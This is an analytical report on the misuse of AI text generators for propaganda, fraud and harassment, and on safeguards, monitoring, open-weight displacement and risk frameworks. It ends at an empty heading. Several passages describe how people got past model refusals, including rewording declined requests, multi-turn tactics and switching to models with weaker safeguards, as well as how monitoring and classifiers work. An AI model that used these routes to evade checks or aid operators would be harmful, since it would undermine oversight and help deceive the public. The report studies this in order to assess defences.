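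These differences in reach are far larger than the gains in persuasion from a better model. In the British experiments, where people had agreed to have a conversation, ten times as much training computation moved opinion by only another 1.59 points. A propagandist with a modest model and access to a popular account will usually do better than one with an excellent model and 800 followers.

Even a large staff may not be enough to reach an audience. A ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement described a programme with hundreds of employees and thousands of fake accounts. When the programme attacked the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi in late 2025, OpenAI found videos with at most four views, and the most popular meme it could trace on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. OpenAI probably saw only part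 of the campaign, which may have reached more people elsewhere.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports similar results for two other Chinese campaigns. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no response, and it rated the activity Category One.

### Borrowing someone else's audience

The operations that spread further usually relied on outlets that already had readers or listeners. Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it by FM radio, shortwave, satellite or television. The Central African operation broadcast every day on a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up in 2017. It also got Russian material onto the national broadcaster by giving places on a Russian training course in exchange for airtime.

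Propagandists without a station of their own can offer articles to real newspapers. OpenAI's "No Bell" case involved an apparently invented Norwegian-trained academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name appeared on 53 articles online. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but news sites across Africa published the articles. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four.

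An Iranian operation used the same method, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operation used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. About a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

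These articles appeared in established outlets, which exposes a gap in Simon and colleagues' argument that better misinformation would still go unseen because people read such outlets. Editors read submissions closely before publishing them, so good prose can matter more there than in a feed. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve their articles and prepare their pitches, though nobody knows how many articles the outlets would have accepted without that help.

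The Russian campaign that OpenAI called "Dark Clark" in the same October report depended more on people. Its operators ran a supposed research centre on the Indian diaspora in Latin America through a fake persona named Mia Clark. They hired local researchers, who wrote much of what the centre published and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

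According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. Yet its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them generate campaign content. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The model made some of the work easier, but the campaigns reached their audiences through the local staff and the sympathetic or careless outlets.

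### Fraud, harassment and private messages

A fraudster can profit from a response rate that would be useless to a political campaign. If one million people see a scam and one in 10,000 falls for it, the fraudster has 100 victims. Election propaganda with the same reach and response rate would change 100 votes out of a million, which would rarely affect the result.

Political campaigns have trouble persuading even the voters they reach. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 follow-up by Simon and Altay, describes an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay also found that the worst predictions about AI did not come true in the 2024 elections. Their evidence on advertising is strong, but it concerns brief messages to people who already hold political views, so we can't infer much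 from it about the influence of a stranger who talks to one lonely person every evening.

Fraudsters who use text generators still have to find their victims. The "Date Bait" gang, which OpenAI thinks was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, aimed its advertisements at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI considers the method of distribution important to any scam's success, however much the scammers use AI. But a gang can buy advertisements if each victim brings in more than the advertisements cost, so a model that helps the gang get more money from each victim also lets it pay to reach more people.

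A private message has to get past a spam filter, but it doesn't compete with thousands of other posts in a recommendation system, and the recipient may well read it. The phishing experiments described earlier show that people open and act on such messages. The clearest political case is the MEK-linked operation, whose agent held conversations under the name of a real Iranian activist and could rely on the trust the activist had already earned from those contacts. The case shows that what Simon and colleagues called speculative in 2023 is now technically possible, but Anthropic gives no evidence that the agent changed anyone's views.

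Harassment may work without reaching anyone beyond its target and the platform's moderators. The Chinese police-linked user described posting abuse at a dissident, provoking him into replying, and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. The user said that X restricted the dissident's account as a result, but OpenAI does not confirm this.

The Breakout Scale was designed for operations that seek a wide audience, so it can miss operations that influence people in other ways. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also covers conversations between a person and an AI, entry into communities, and information that models have absorbed. An agent that quietly gained the trust of 30 officials could stay in Category One while doing more damage than a campaign in Category Four.

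### Manufactured consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2025) describes one way better models might overcome the limit on attention. A swarm is a group of commonly controlled AI personas that adapt to one another and to the people they meet. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeat a slogan. Swarm members could give different reasons for the same view, answer objections and spend months becoming accepted in an online community. Real members might then conclude that most people around them agreed with that view, which the paper calls a "synthetic consensus".

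This would make posting in volume useful again. The tenth post from one account adds little, but ten posts that seem to come from ten neighbours may persuade someone who would have ignored any one of them. The swarm also wouldn't need to reach anyone outside that community.

This claim is mostly inferred from what models can do, and known attempts to fake consensus have had little success. The Malaysian platform's fake accounts apparently never reached authentic communities. In "Trolling Stone", a campaign in support of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, the fake accounts mostly commented on the operation's own articles, and its Facebook posts typically received fewer than ten reactions. These operations were much cruder than the swarms Schroeder and colleagues describe, so their failure does not rule out success by better ones.

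*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, considers combined human and AI campaigns more likely than fully autonomous ones, because effective operations still depend on networks of local people. The radio station in Bangui and the research centre in Latin America both fit that description.

Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could fill the web with text for future models to learn from. Such text could have an effect even on a site with no human visitors. The propagandist would still face a distribution problem, since the effect would depend on which pages developers collect and how they filter them, but people's limited attention would no longer matter.

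### Where distribution limits the gains from capability

The difficulty of reaching readers limits the gains from better models most for public posts and websites that start with no audience. Their authors already have more text than anyone will read, and a better model does little to attract readers. State media already have an audience, so a better model mainly reduces the work of filling their schedules. It probably helps more with articles submitted to editors, at least until they are good enough to be accepted routinely.

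The limit is much weaker for fraud, impersonation and harassment, which can succeed with very few readers. Any improvement in a model's ability to converse, or to judge what a particular person will believe, can directly increase the harm they cause. Swarms fall somewhere between the two, because each persona has to reach only a small community but must stay active there for months.

Better models may also make it easier to reach an audience. The Chinese technology company behind the campaign against data centres had studied how Facebook's groups, hashtags, advertisements and recommendations could help its accounts grow. It used ChatGPT to polish its reports on this and asked it for code to automate logins on several platforms. An agent that could do all of this work well, keeping accounts active and learning which communities would accept them, would help propagandists distribute text as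 well as write it. Its accounts would still compete with everyone else's for the same readers.

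## Access and safeguards as models improve

A fraudster or propagandist needs access to a model as well as an audience. The company that runs the model can refuse a request, or review or close an account. How well these measures work depends on whether the company can recognise misuse and on what the person could use instead.

### The misuse chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls the path from a capability to a harm the "misuse chain". A person obtains the means to do harm, the misuse hurts someone, and others can then respond. Defenders can intervene at each stage. The table applies the chain to an influence operation on social media.

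| Stage | What defenders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: the model | Limit what it writes and who can use it | A writing tool refuses to invent eyewitnesses |
| Capabilities: everything else | Limit access to other things the operation needs | A platform charges for accounts or checks identity documents |
| Harm | Reduce how many people see or believe the text | A platform labels a suspicious post or slows its spread |
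| Response | Punish those responsible and change the rules | Prosecutors charge the operators |

Many later interventions work regardless of which model the person used. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took the comments seriously until the student told them a model had written them. Partly in response, the US government added checks to its website for public comments on federal rules, such as CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to stop automated submissions. Spam filters are another example. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it.

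Interventions at the start of the chain tend to restrict honest users more, because nobody yet knows how they will use the text. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's summary of their paper, gives the example of forbidding a model to write anything about violence. That would also stop people from using it to write or analyse fiction that contains violence. Defenders have more information later in the chain. For example, a bank that sees a customer about to pay a known fraudster can stop the payment without blocking anybody's email.

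To weigh these costs, Anderljung and Hazell multiply four ratios:

Safeguards on a text generator can prevent harm from misuse, but they can also reduce the benefit of honest use. The ratio of harm prevented to benefit lost is the product of four ratios: the number of misuses to the number of honest uses, the harm per misuse to the benefit per honest use, the share of misuses caught to the share of honest uses caught, and the effect on each misuse caught to the effect on each honest use caught.

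An intervention does more good than harm if the harm it prevents, divided by the benefit it destroys, is above 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a writing tool receives a million requests, 1,000 of them malicious. Each malicious request would do $50 of harm, and each honest one is worth 20 cents to the user. A filter that blocks 80% of the malicious requests and 2% of the honest ones prevents $40,000 of harm and destroys about $4,000 of benefit, so the result is about 10. If the malicious requests look like ordinary office emails, the filter might block only 30% of them, along with 10% of the honest ones. It would then prevent $15,000 of harm and destroy about $20,000 of benefit, for a result of about 0.75.

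A better model can change every term. If it doubles both the harm from each misuse and the benefit from each honest use, the result stays the same unless the filter becomes more accurate. Anderljung and Hazell still expect restrictions on capabilities to become more justified as models improve. They think the case is strongest when the potential harm is large, later interventions are not enough, and a precise restriction is available.

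Ordinary prose meets these conditions poorly because a single text usually does little harm and precise restrictions are rarely possible. For phishing, Anderljung and Hazell therefore put more weight on keeping advanced models on a company's servers, where the company can record suspicious requests and investigate users who make many of them. This barely affects honest users and makes the later stages of the chain work better.

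### How a hosted writing tool limits misuse

In a hosted writing tool, the model runs on the company's computers, so the company can examine every request. Post-training teaches the model to decline some requests. A classifier, a separate model or program, scores the request or the draft and can block it or flag the account. Automated monitoring looks for patterns across an account's requests, and investigators decide whether to ban the account. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lists user verification, which makes it harder for a banned person to return, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses.

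In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), robust refusals are meant to keep malicious users from getting any help, while monitoring is meant to stop those who still get help before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. OpenAI can also limit access to people it trusts. This suits a specialised hacking model better than a general writing tool, which loses most of its value if few people can use it.

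A refusal has to be based on what the model can read in one conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor, and also Anderljung and Hazell, point out that this rarely shows whether an ordinary-looking email is meant for phishing. Asking users about their purpose helps only if they answer honestly. An account's history is harder to disguise. A shop may ask for one polite payment reminder in its own name, but an account that asks for 200 of them in the names of 40 banks gives investigators much more evidence.

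Users can also learn from a refusal what to change. The operators of the Malaysian election platform could reword a request that Claude had declined, whereas someone whose account is under quiet review doesn't know to do so. Anderljung and Hazell note that detection often works best when people don't know how it works, as with speed cameras in secret locations. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how well a company's monitoring works, and monitoring requires the company to examine private writing, which angered AI Dungeon's players in 2021.

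### Whether protection improves with capability

Better models could serve as better safeguards because they take more of the context into account. A recent model can identify how the parts of a story relate to each other, which AI Dungeon's blocklist could not. The same ability lets a classifier recognise a disguised request, at least if the conversation contains enough clues.

In April 2026 Anthropic tested two of its models on 600 prompts about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Each model had to decline the harmful ones and help with the others, so a model that refused everything would have scored only 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time, or about one mistake in 600.

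Both models did worse in simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation than they did on the 600 single prompts. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Real operators spread a harmful project over several turns, which makes each request look more innocent, so the single prompts are a poor guide to how the models would handle a determined propagandist.

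Opus 4.7, the more capable model, made fewer mistakes on both tests. This is weak evidence that capability improves protection, because two models from one company can also differ in their safety training. Anthropic also does not report how many conversations it simulated, so the gap of four percentage points could be partly chance. On the single prompts, both models scored too close to the maximum to show much difference.

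With an error rate of 6%, someone who keeps trying can still succeed. If each conversation had an independent 6% chance of going wrong, an operator who started 20 would have a 71% chance of at least one success. At 10%, the chance would be 88%. In practice, repeated attempts also give Anthropic more opportunities to notice the account, and the company adds monitoring and further instructions to the models once they are in use.

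Despite these scores, testers for the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, could bypass the safeguards on four leading platforms (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026).

Safeguards that fail less often may not reduce harm, because a better model gives more help each time they fail. If a new model's safeguards fail 6% of the time and the old model's failed 10% of the time, the benefit disappears once each failure does two-thirds more harm. Such an increase is unlikely for short propaganda posts, which hardly improve with a better model, but more plausible for an agent that can run a whole campaign after a single failure.

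### A refusal that did not stop the operation

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user's proposals included posting negative comments about her, sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and stirring up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help, according to OpenAI, and the user stopped for a while.

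At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report covered five of the six themes in the original plan, leaving out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online. On Pixiv, one account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

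Moving to another tool or method after a refusal is called displacement. The refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. The programme had hundreds of staff, including people who could finish the plan themselves. The user also claimed that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nobody outside the programme knows whether a person or another model took over the planning.

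The campaign got little attention, but the refusal probably had nothing to do with that, because the programme as a whole got little attention too. In one update, the user wrote that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments.

The operators came back to ChatGPT for office work, although they apparently had other models. This gave OpenAI most of what it knows about the programme, and much more than a refusal alone would have revealed. Refusals can also be uneven within a single account. ChatGPT declined to plan the campaign but had edited other reports on the same kind of work.

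The earlier example with invented payoffs illustrates how displacement reduces the value of a refusal. At the starting point, 5 in 100 potential fraudsters succeeded. The best model halved the cost of an attempt to $25 and doubled the success rate to 20%, which raised that number to 17.5 in 100. Suppose the best model refuses all of them, but they can use a slightly worse open-weight model that costs $30 per attempt and works 18% of the time. The threshold payoff is then $167, so 83% try and 15 in 100 succeed. The refusals prevent only 2.5 of the 12.5 extra frauds that the best model would have caused.

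This example overstates displacement because it assumes that everyone switches models. Some people lack the skill to set up another model, and others give up when a tool refuses. The example fits a well-staffed operation better than a casual fraudster. Musser's cost model similarly implies that monitoring a hosted model does little to deter propagandists once a usable open-weight model exists.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

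The value of a refusal depends partly on how good the open-weight alternatives are. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests. The eight-point gap on that index was similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests may be more reliable, because developers can train on public questions, even by accident. For hacking, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings,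 gives six to seven months as of October.

None of these estimates measures deceptive writing, but the lag no longer matters for much of it. In the earlier experiments, older models wrote short articles that passed as human, and even a small open-weight model wrote persuasive political messages. Someone who wants fake reviews or short propaganda posts doesn't need the latest hosted model, so stricter refusals in that model will do little to stop them. Safeguards on open-weight models won't reliably stop them either, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

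The lag matters more for abilities that have only just appeared. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's test of autonomous influence operations. An open-weight model would match it in January 2027 if the lag in this skill were four months, or in July if it were ten. The lag for hacking, which would put the date in March or April, may be the best guide because both tasks require a model to carry out many steps in a row. Many small groups would have to wait longer, because a model that large would still need expensive hardware.

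Safeguards on hosted models can give platforms, banks and investigators several months to prepare for a new ability. The delay helps only if they use it, for instance to improve checks on new accounts before agents that can manage thousands of accounts become freely available.

### How developers and the EU classify manipulation

Developers also have to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to delay a release. OpenAI, Google and the European Union have disagreed about whether persuasion is one of them.

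An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. The new version tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.

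OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without saying which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where media came from. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) handles persuasion through OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI therefore still acts against influence operations, but no level of persuasiveness would by itself require extra safeguards before a release.

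Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Another researcher, who was not named, thought it reasonable to handle such misuse through OpenAI's terms of service. This researcher said that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly dangerous than help with a chemical attack. The point about testing is now somewhat weaker, because the British experiments measured the persuasiveness of 19 models in conversation. But a ten-point change on an opinion scale is far from evidence of severe harm.

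OpenAI may change the policy again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed that threshold, but still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. The revision was a response to hacking, so it may not bring persuasion back.

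Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. The current version, published in April 2026, applies the threshold to a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must happen during interactions with the model and be likely to add harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to assess the remaining risk and make a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

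Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It also recommends against very costly protection for the model's parameters, reasoning that manipulation does harm more slowly than other threats and that society can defend itself. It still recommends the same level of security as for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks. Google DeepMind (2026) judges how close a model is to the threshold by measuring how well it manipulates people and how readily it tries to. Its experiments record people's attitudes before and after a conversation and compare the results with a condition without AI.

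The EU requires more regular attention to manipulation. Companies can voluntarily follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code's safety rules concern the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these rules require developers always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Developers must keep assessing and reducing each risk until it is acceptable. A company that has signed this part of the code must therefore assess manipulation even if its own framework leaves it out.

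The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", as quoted by the European Partnership for Democracy (2025). The targets are either large numbers of people or individuals whose decisions have serious consequences. The Partnership wants the list of risks to name concrete threats to elections, such as personalised messages that discourage people from voting. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, notes that the code includes harm to democratic processes among its examples of systemic risk and requires signatories to write scenarios of how each risk could arise. Signatories are still working out how to do this, and CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting on the subject.

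The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Competition could weaken the companies' own rules. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google may also consider what other public models can do when it judges how much risk a release would add. This is sensible for a single release, because it adds little risk when an equivalent model is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, a single poorly protected open-weight model can lower the standard for all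 of them.

All three sets of rules mainly address large-scale harm. A romance scam that takes one person's savings would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm or Google's threshold, and it would fit the EU definition only if the scammers targeted very many people. Yet models' improving conversational ability is likely to help abusers most with fraud. Protection against fraud depends largely on ordinary usage policies, account monitoring and criminal law.

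## What recorded misuse shows and cannot show

Since 2019, text generators have become far better and known cases of misuse have become far more common. Better models could have led to more abuse, but growth in the number of people who use the models and the number who look for abuse could also explain the rise in known cases on its own.

### From no known cases to regular reports

When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases of it. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became "more reliable and coherent". It also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

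More than three years later, in March 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they knew of no documented malicious use apart from one research study. Someone had just leaked Meta's LLaMA, which became the most capable model the public could download, and many experts expected a sharp rise in scams and disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that slightly weaker models had been available for years without such a rise.

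They doubted that malicious use had gone unreported, because many embarrassing but non-malicious uses had been reported. Students had cheated on homework, bots had flooded a science-fiction magazine with submissions, and CNET had published investment advice full of errors. But these cases were easy to notice. An editor who receives hundreds of machine-written stories can see that something is wrong, while a scam victim may never find out who or what wrote the messages.

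Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that writing had never been the hard part of spam. A spammer mainly has to find the few people who will fall for the scam, and a clumsy message can help, because the people who answer it are more likely to pay. This reasoning depends on replies taking a lot of work to handle. If a model can keep up the conversation, the spammer can pursue doubtful replies too. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models.

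They suggested that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still absent a few months after the leak. Reports did appear. DC Weekly began rewriting its articles with a model that September, and in early 2024 OpenAI began publishing regular accounts of the operations it disrupted. Anthropic published similar reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The leak may have had little to do with this, since the model DC Weekly accidentally mentioned was GPT-3, which ran on OpenAI's computers.

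The companies' reporting also changed over this period. OpenAI began publishing cases of fraud only about a year before February 2026, so their appearance in 2025 does not show that fraudsters started using ChatGPT then. The models also became much easier to use, since GPT-2 users had to run code and ChatGPT users need only a web browser. The rise in known cases fits OpenAI's 2019 prediction, but it does not show how much of the increase came from better writing, easier access or more investigators.

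### Simple methods in 191 cases

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, analysed 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, found the reports through keyword searches and a tool that gathers content from millions of websites and social media accounts. They excluded accidents and model errors but included attacks on AI systems and the misuse of images, audio and video as well as text.

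Most cases involved capabilities that were easy to access and required little technical expertise. The most common tactics were depicting real or invented people and faking evidence, usually to influence public opinion, commit fraud or make a profit.

The models' capability may still have mattered. Marchal and colleagues considered how much skill the user needed, not how good the model was, and better models often let people get by with less skill. In one case, automated phone calls imitated President Biden's voice in an apparent attempt to keep people in New Hampshire from voting. The caller needed little expertise because the software was good at copying voices.

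Journalists also notice clumsy fakes more easily than covert operations or new methods, which may go unreported, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the study's material came from researchers rather than criminals. Its example of using a model to send bulk messages is the experiment described earlier, in which researchers sent state legislators letters written by GPT-3. Most of the attacks on AI systems were also research demonstrations.

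### Incident counts

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects documented cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022.

Human editors check each submission to see whether AI was sufficiently involved. This makes the records more reliable but slower to appear. The records are also weighted towards prominent events and English-language media. The editors also update the totals for past years, so the 2025 figure may change. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes the database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, so the count depends partly on journalists' interest in AI.

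The OECD runs a separate monitor that uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages. It found 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts have risen sharply, but the gap between them shows how much the total depends on the collection method.

Both counts include more than the misuse of text generators. In one of Stanford HAI's examples from 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler after its developer relaxed the safety filters, which was largely a failure by the developer. In another, fraudsters used fake videos of the actor Jin Dong, as well as messages, to convince fans that they were in a private relationship with him.

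### Which Claude models people misused

The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report cover December 2025 to August 2026 and involve Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved the company's strongest classes, Fable and Mythos. In illicit distillation, a company secretly collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own model. There are several possible reasons why no propaganda or fraud cases involved the strongest classes, one of which is that propagandists and fraudsters do not need the best models.

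One reason is that they had little time to use these models. Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Fable was public for about 65 of the roughly 270 days the report covers. Mythos models were available only to vetted organisations.

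We can infer little from Fable's absence. If each of the report's nine influence operations used Claude at one random moment in the period, and every operator wanted the strongest public model, there would still be roughly an 8% chance that none of them used Fable. If only half of the operators wanted the strongest model, the chance would be about 32%. The true chance is probably higher, because some operations began long before June and Anthropic had less time to catch those that started in July or August.

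In some fields, safeguards affected which models people used. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. A researcher studying dangerous bird flu viruses used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on stronger models.

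The new classifiers in Fable 5 cover hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, according to Anthropic. They don't target propaganda or romance scams, so they probably don't explain why the report contains no cases of either on Fable. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a hacker who chose Fable could have received help from Opus.

Poor monitoring of Fable is a less likely explanation. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for misuse. Some business customers using its other models can arrange for Anthropic to keep none of their traffic.

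Fable 5's price may have put off people who needed a lot of text. It costs twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The price is $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) read and $50 per million written, so writing a 1,000-word article costs only about seven cents. The difference matters more to large operations. A Chinese app studio that used Claude to pose as thousands of people on dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If Claude read 1,000 tokens and wrote 50 for each message, Fable would have cost $29,500 and an Opus model about half as much. Price would not deter the hackers who used stolen access keys, because the keys' owners paid.

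Finally, the Opus models may have been good enough. In Anthropic's tests of autonomous influence operations, Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, so a propagandist who chose Opus gave up little. For ordinary propaganda and fraud, Fable's short time on the market and the quality of the Opus models seem the most likely explanations. A report on a full year in which everyone could use Fable would be much better evidence of whether abusers want the strongest model.

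### Why the counts cannot give a rate

To find out whether people have become more likely to misuse text generators, we need to know how many people use them. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in about a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, a much larger increase than the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database. The database covers every kind of AI and ChatGPT is only one product, so dividing incidents by users would be a poor measure of how misuse has changed. It would suggest that incidents per user fell by more than half.

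The following example uses ChatGPT's user numbers, but the other figures are invented. In it, the share of users who misuse the model halves, while investigators become twice as good at finding them.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 200 million | 700 million |
| Share who misuse the model | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| People who misuse it | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Share of them in public records | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
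| Recorded cases | 100 | 350 |

Recorded cases rise by 250% and the number of people misusing the model rises by 75%, but each user is half as likely as before to misuse it. A newspaper that reported only the last row would suggest that misuse had risen enormously.

Records can also hide an increase. If half of the 35,000 people moved to open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can see what they do, recorded cases would fall from 350 to about 175. A reader might conclude from the drop that safeguards had worked.

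Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic picks those that are notable or new. A type of misuse can therefore disappear from these reports as it becomes common. A fraudster using a model to polish emails, for example, is no longer notable or new.

Even counting the people involved is difficult. The man behind the fake news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so a tally of banned accounts would count him many times. Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, could appear in Anthropic's records.

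Surveys avoid some of these problems because they cover a defined group of people. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's count rose by more than half. However, the affected organisations reported more incidents each, with the share reporting three to five rising from 30% to 50%. The survey covered all AI incidents in organisations, not just misuse, so the comparison shows only that the number of recorded incidents can rise while the share of organisations affected stays the same.

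### AI-written text is not a measure of misuse

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, though most of that text probably has nothing to do with misuse. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

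Detectors make mistakes, so the researchers corrected for them. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

For example, if a detector flags 26% of pages, catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 3% of human text, the true share of AI pages is 25%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model in which error rates vary with language, type of site and length of text. They estimated false alarms partly from pages archived before 2022, when there was very little AI text.

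AI text was most common on sites that few others link to, at 27.5%, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites. The less connected sites include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, such as those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. A page that a roofing contractor tidied up with a chatbot would count the same as a page on a fake news site.

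An audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers. A local paper that uses a model to write up a school board meeting isn't trying to defraud its readers, though the practice may annoy them.

By contrast, AI text seems to make up little of the misleading material that people notice. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. This figure isn't directly comparable with the share of web pages, because it covers different material from an earlier period and leaves out AI-generated content that nobody flagged as misleading or that wasn't recognised as AI-generated.

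### Data that would allow a real test

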